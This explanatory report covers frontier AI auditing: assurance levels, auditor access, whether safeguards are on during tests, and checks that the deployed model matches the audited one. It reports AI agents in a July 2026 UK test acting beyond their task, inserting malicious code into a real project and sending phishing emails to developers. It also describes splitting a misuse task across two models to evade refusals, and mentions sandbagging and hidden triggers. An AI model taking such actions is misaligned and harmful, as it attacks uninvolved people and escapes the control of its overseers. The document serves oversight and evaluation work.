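*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit of a leading AI company state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level combines access, time and methods, and includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Duration | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | queries to several versions, with reasoning traces and token scores; control over safety filters; some internal documents | a few weeks to a few months | tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks on the system, interviews with key staff | achievable now |
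| AAL-2, moderate | some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety records; staff in several departments | at least months | repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, searching for sandbagging, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | full internals of all models; all training data; authority to examine any decision | several years | continuous monitoring of models and computing power, review of major decisions as they happen | uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
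| AAL-4, very high | tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | continuous | hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and can report, for example, that three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch carelessness and selectively reported results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, as in verifying arms-control treaties.

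Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the higher levels would cost several million a year.

AAL-1 access is described as black-box, although it includes token scores, which Cen and Alur class as gray-box access. An audit report should therefore state the level and list what the auditor received. The levels are a plan, and nobody has yet measured their benefits. The auditors in the sandbagging experiment had some of the access and methods of AAL-2 and still misjudged three of five models.

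### What auditors get in practice

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access of ordinary users. The assessments were voluntary, took place under confidential contracts and usually covered a single point in time. Companies could influence when the assessments happened, what they covered and what became public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

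Government institutes sometimes get more access. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had access to a pre-release snapshot of a model. They tested whether models would sabotage research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases.

After several of its models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation by METR. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Interviewing employees in this way resembles an AAL-2 audit, but the investigation covers only these incidents, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

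Laws often require assessments without giving outsiders deep access. In their 2024 survey, Cen and Alur found that the EU's AI Act lets some providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, while others need an outside body. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and provides for special access to data for researchers. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but does not make them reveal trade secrets.

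Brundage and colleagues compare newer rules written specifically for advanced AI by the risks they cover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover both only partly. Requiring a company to manage a risk does not necessarily let an auditor inspect its weights or records, and confidential contracts still typically set the terms of access.

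Brundage and colleagues suggest putting pressure on companies that refuse access without good reason by having auditors draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can. In Cen and Alur's terms, this shifts the burden of proof to the company.

### Which system the audit covers

An audit can be right about a model and still mislead people about the risk if someone treats one part of a company's operations as if it represented the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company may run internal research models and custom versions with weaker safeguards alongside its public chatbot. A new tool or a looser filter can change a system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Strong safeguards on the public product are also of little use if someone steals the weights and runs them without those safeguards.

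The adversary may also use models from several companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that two models can each pass a misuse test and still enable misuse together. The adversary gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a weaker model that will do it but can't manage the difficult work. In one set of tests, a combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

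The adversary never had to defeat the capable model's safeguards, so better refusal training would not necessarily have stopped this misuse. Another language model judged the results, and all the models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Some pairs did no better than the weaker model alone. Still, an auditor who tests one model in isolation cannot detect this kind of misuse, and the risk can grow after the audit when another company releases a new model.

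Safety auditors have no counterpart to the composition rules of differential privacy, so they have to test plausible combinations directly.

### Safeguards on or off

Companies usually surround a model with safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Whether an auditor should switch them off depends on the claim under test:

| | The test finds dangerous behaviour | The test finds none |
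|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | the product can fail in this way | the product withstood these attempts, but the model may be dangerous without its safeguards |
| **Safeguards off** | the model can behave this way, but the safeguards might stop it | some reassurance even if the safeguards fail, provided the test was good enough to bring out the behaviour |

If the hospital wants to know whether patients can get dangerous instructions from its chatbot, the auditor should test the chatbot as patients will use it. If the company claims that its model is too weak to help with a serious attack, the auditor should remove the safeguards, because a refusal could hide the model's ability to help. A bad result without them does not show that an ordinary user could cause the same harm, and the same limit applies to a privacy audit that gives the adversary extra access.

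The auditor must also check that the company serves the same model it submitted for audit. Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical signatures for this check at AAL-2. For example, the auditor could ask each model the same question 400 times. If the audited model begins with "Yes" in 60% of its answers and the deployed model does so in 50%, the gap is nearly three standard errors, so the two models probably differ. Combining many questions makes the test more sensitive.

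A mismatch may come from a new system prompt or filter, so the auditor still has to find the cause. A match on ordinary questions does not rule out a difference, like the secret loyalty, that appears only after a rare trigger. The match also becomes outdated when the company changes the system, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding.

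### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

Some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that these occurred in 10 of the attempts, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The Record adds that an agent invented online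 identities and sent phishing emails to developers. The project's developer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The test shows that these models will sometimes attack strangers while trying to solve a hacking challenge, without anyone telling them to. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent chose the harmful route immediately, even though it had instructions for the intended solution. The rate of 10 attempts out of 122, or 8%, is not an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use, because AISI chose the challenges and removed two barriers at once. To find out how much each barrier matters, AISI would have to repeat the test with only the safeguards restored, and again with only internet access blocked. The counts of 17 and two do not rank the models unless each made a similar number of attempts.

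AISI stated that the test conditions do not reflect commercial use. That caveat is fair for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model of the same class, which has safety classifiers. It is less reassuring for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies this model without those classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work. The lack of classifiers in the test therefore matches how these organisations normally use the model. Their risk depends on the tasks they set, the network access they allow and how closely they watch the agents.

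Interpreting the result also depends on what the agents had been told. In separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, its models also ran without cyber safeguards, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had reason to think their targets were not real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the internet access in the AISI test was deliberate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had instructed the models to avoid the internet, and that in early August AISI did not yet know whether the agents thought the scenario was fictional. If they did, the test provides little evidence about whether they would knowingly attack real people, although an agent that mistakes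 a real target for a fictional one can still do harm.
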